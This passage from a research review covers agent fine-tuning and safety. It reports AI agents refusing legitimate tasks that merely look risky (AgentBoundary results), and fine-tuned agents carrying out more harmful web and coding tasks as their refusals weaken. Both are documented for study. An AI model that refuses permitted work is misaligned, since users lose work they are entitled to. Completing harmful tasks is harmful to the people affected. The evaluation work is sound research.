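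The training also had some effect beyond openly malicious requests. On PrivacyLens, Qwen2.5 leaked private information in 26% of runs, down from 32%, and became slightly more helpful. Phi-4's leak rate fell from 38% to 32%, but its helpfulness also fell, from 0.87 to 0.76, so part of the drop in leaks may have come from the model doing less. On a benchmark of ordinary function calling, Qwen2.5's accuracy on standard multi-turn tasks rose from 21.0% to 28.5%.

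### When training for agent skills weakens refusal

Most tool training aims to improve skill and includes no refusals. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues measured how such training affects safety. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on harmless demonstrations of web navigation, and the same three plus two proprietary models on harmless coding tasks. They then tested the models on 63 harmful web tasks and on a benchmark of dangerous code. Operating websites and writing code isn't quite the same as filling in a JSON call. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

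| Model | Web: harmful tasks completed | Web: refused | Code: harmful tasks completed | Code: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GLM-4 9B | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | not tested | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not tested | not tested | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

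Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but weaker refusal is only part of the reason. On the web tasks, Qwen's refusals rose from two to eight, while the harmful tasks it completed rose from nine to 36. Since it had rarely refused before, it had presumably been failing at many of these tasks, and fine-tuning made it more competent. On the web tasks, only Llama refused less often after fine-tuning. On the coding tasks, all five models did, though GPT-4o mini's rate barely changed.

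In Llama, the change is visible in the first few tokens. Before fine-tuning, all its refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave much higher probabilities to tokens that begin the task. We would expect this from the training loss, because the demonstrations always begin with an action.

Hahm and colleagues tried to reverse this by starting every response with "I can't". Llama then refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. When fine-tuned to write code, it refused only 11.1% of the harmful coding tasks with this opening and completed 48.1%. Automatically searching for better openings worked much better. Across the open-weight models, on both web and coding tasks, refusals of harmful tasks rose substantially and success on benign tasks fell by about two points on average.

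The fine-tuned agents still appeared to represent harm internally. Hahm and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate harmful from benign chat requests and applied it to harmful web tasks. The probe's average score over the whole input remained positive, but its score at the last token was low. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Steering Llama along the probe's direction raised its refusal rate on the harmful web tasks from 0% to 95.9%, but also caused refusals of benign tasks. The probe gave high scores to phrases such as "hacking tools", so its scores may partly reflect alarming words rather than harm.

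General safety benchmarks may not reveal this kind of damage. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on several sets of agent data, including ToolACE, one of the two public datasets in *AgentAlign*'s mixture. The models all lost about the same amount on four general safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and a test of toxic language, but differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. These benchmarks don't test refusal, so the result isn't direct evidence about it.

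Mixing safety examples into the skill training can prevent much of the problem. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 9B to operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. The training data included ordinary tasks, refusals, and tasks the agent has to finish while avoiding a hazard, such as finding the real site after meeting a fake login page. The trained agent completed 49.7% of ordinary desktop tasks in one test set and avoided harm in 66.3% of cases on OS-BLIND, a benchmark in which harmless-looking instructions lead to harm in context.

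Kang and colleagues then gave the agent a second round of skill training, using reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone. Its completion rate rose to 54.2%, and its harm-avoidance rate fell by only two points, to 64.3%. Most of the safety gain came from the refusal examples, as in *AgentAlign*, while the hazard examples helped preserve the agent's usefulness. The avoidance rate is the share of cases without a completed attack, so it would also rise if the agent failed for other reasons.

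### Tasks that look risky but are allowed

AgentHarm's benign tasks are a fairly lenient test for over-refusal, because most of them look harmless as well as being harmless. A model that reacted only to alarming words would carry out a request to report a lost passport and refuse an order for a forged one. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, designed a harder test by varying separately how risky a task looks and whether it is allowed. Each family contains four tasks with the same tools and workflow. For `change_grade`, a family might look like this:

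| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | A lecturer corrects a typing error | A request to "sync the marks" includes a change that the records show nobody approved |
| Looks risky | A lecturer overrides a locked grade, and the records contain the exam board's approval | A student asks for a forged grade |

The deciding fact may appear only when the agent opens the records. A model that relies on the request alone would then get at least one of the four wrong.

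The researchers ran 14 models and three agent frameworks on 1,000 families. Language models scored each full run from 0 to 3 on usefulness and safety, and human scores were within one point of theirs in 91% and 97% of comparisons, respectively. The table shows the two hardest kinds of task for some of the models.

| Model | Risky-looking but allowed: completed (%) | Routine-looking but forbidden: blocked (%) |
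|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4 | 99.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.1 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B Uncensored | 90.2 | 66.4 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.6 | 78.7 |

The most useful comparison is between the two versions of Qwen3.8. The ordinary version completed 37% of the allowed tasks that looked risky, while the "uncensored" version, presumably altered to refuse less, completed 90%. The ordinary version's low score must therefore come largely from over-refusal, not from the difficulty of the tasks. SmolLM3 had the opposite problem. It blocked most forbidden actions but could do almost nothing else.

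The surrounding software also affects over-refusal. Running GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a framework that encourages the model to keep using tools until the task is finished, raised its completion rate on allowed tasks that look risky from 28.7% to 36.6%, while its blocking rate stayed at 99.5%. Some of the over-refusal therefore seems avoidable without a loss of safety.

These results strengthen the objection to tool-based safety training but don't settle it. Current models clearly refuse legitimate tool use because it looks risky. Yang and colleagues didn't test any model trained with *AgentAlign* or MOSAIC, so we don't know whether either method makes this better or worse. *AgentAlign*'s borderline examples should help in principle. Testing its three models on the four kinds of task, before and after training, would show whether they had learned to check permission or only to avoid whatever looks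 dangerous.

One possible remedy is to train on errors in both directions. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model, based on Qwen3 14B, to rewrite an agent's reasoning just before each action. Its training examples included unsafe plans that it should redirect, mistaken refusals that it should reverse, and sound reasoning that it should leave unchanged. Across ten models and frameworks, the completion rate for allowed tasks that looked risky rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and the blocking rate for forbidden tasks that looked routine rose by an average of 5.4 points.

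An untrained version of the rewriting model produced part of the effect. With it, GPT-5.5 completed 46.7% of the risky-looking allowed tasks but blocked only 87.6% of the routine-looking forbidden actions. The trained version raised completion to 57.8% and brought blocking back to 99.5%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the untrained version provided nearly all of the gain in completion, and training mainly improved safety.

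GPT-5.5's safety score over all four kinds of task still fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, a drop that these two measures don't capture. Since the model blocked as many routine-looking forbidden actions as before, the whole drop must come from the other three kinds, at about five points each on average. Some of it may come from allowed tasks that the model now attempts and handles carelessly. If all of it came from the openly harmful tasks, safety there would have fallen by about 16 points, and training the model to reverse mistaken refusals would also have reversed some correct ones.
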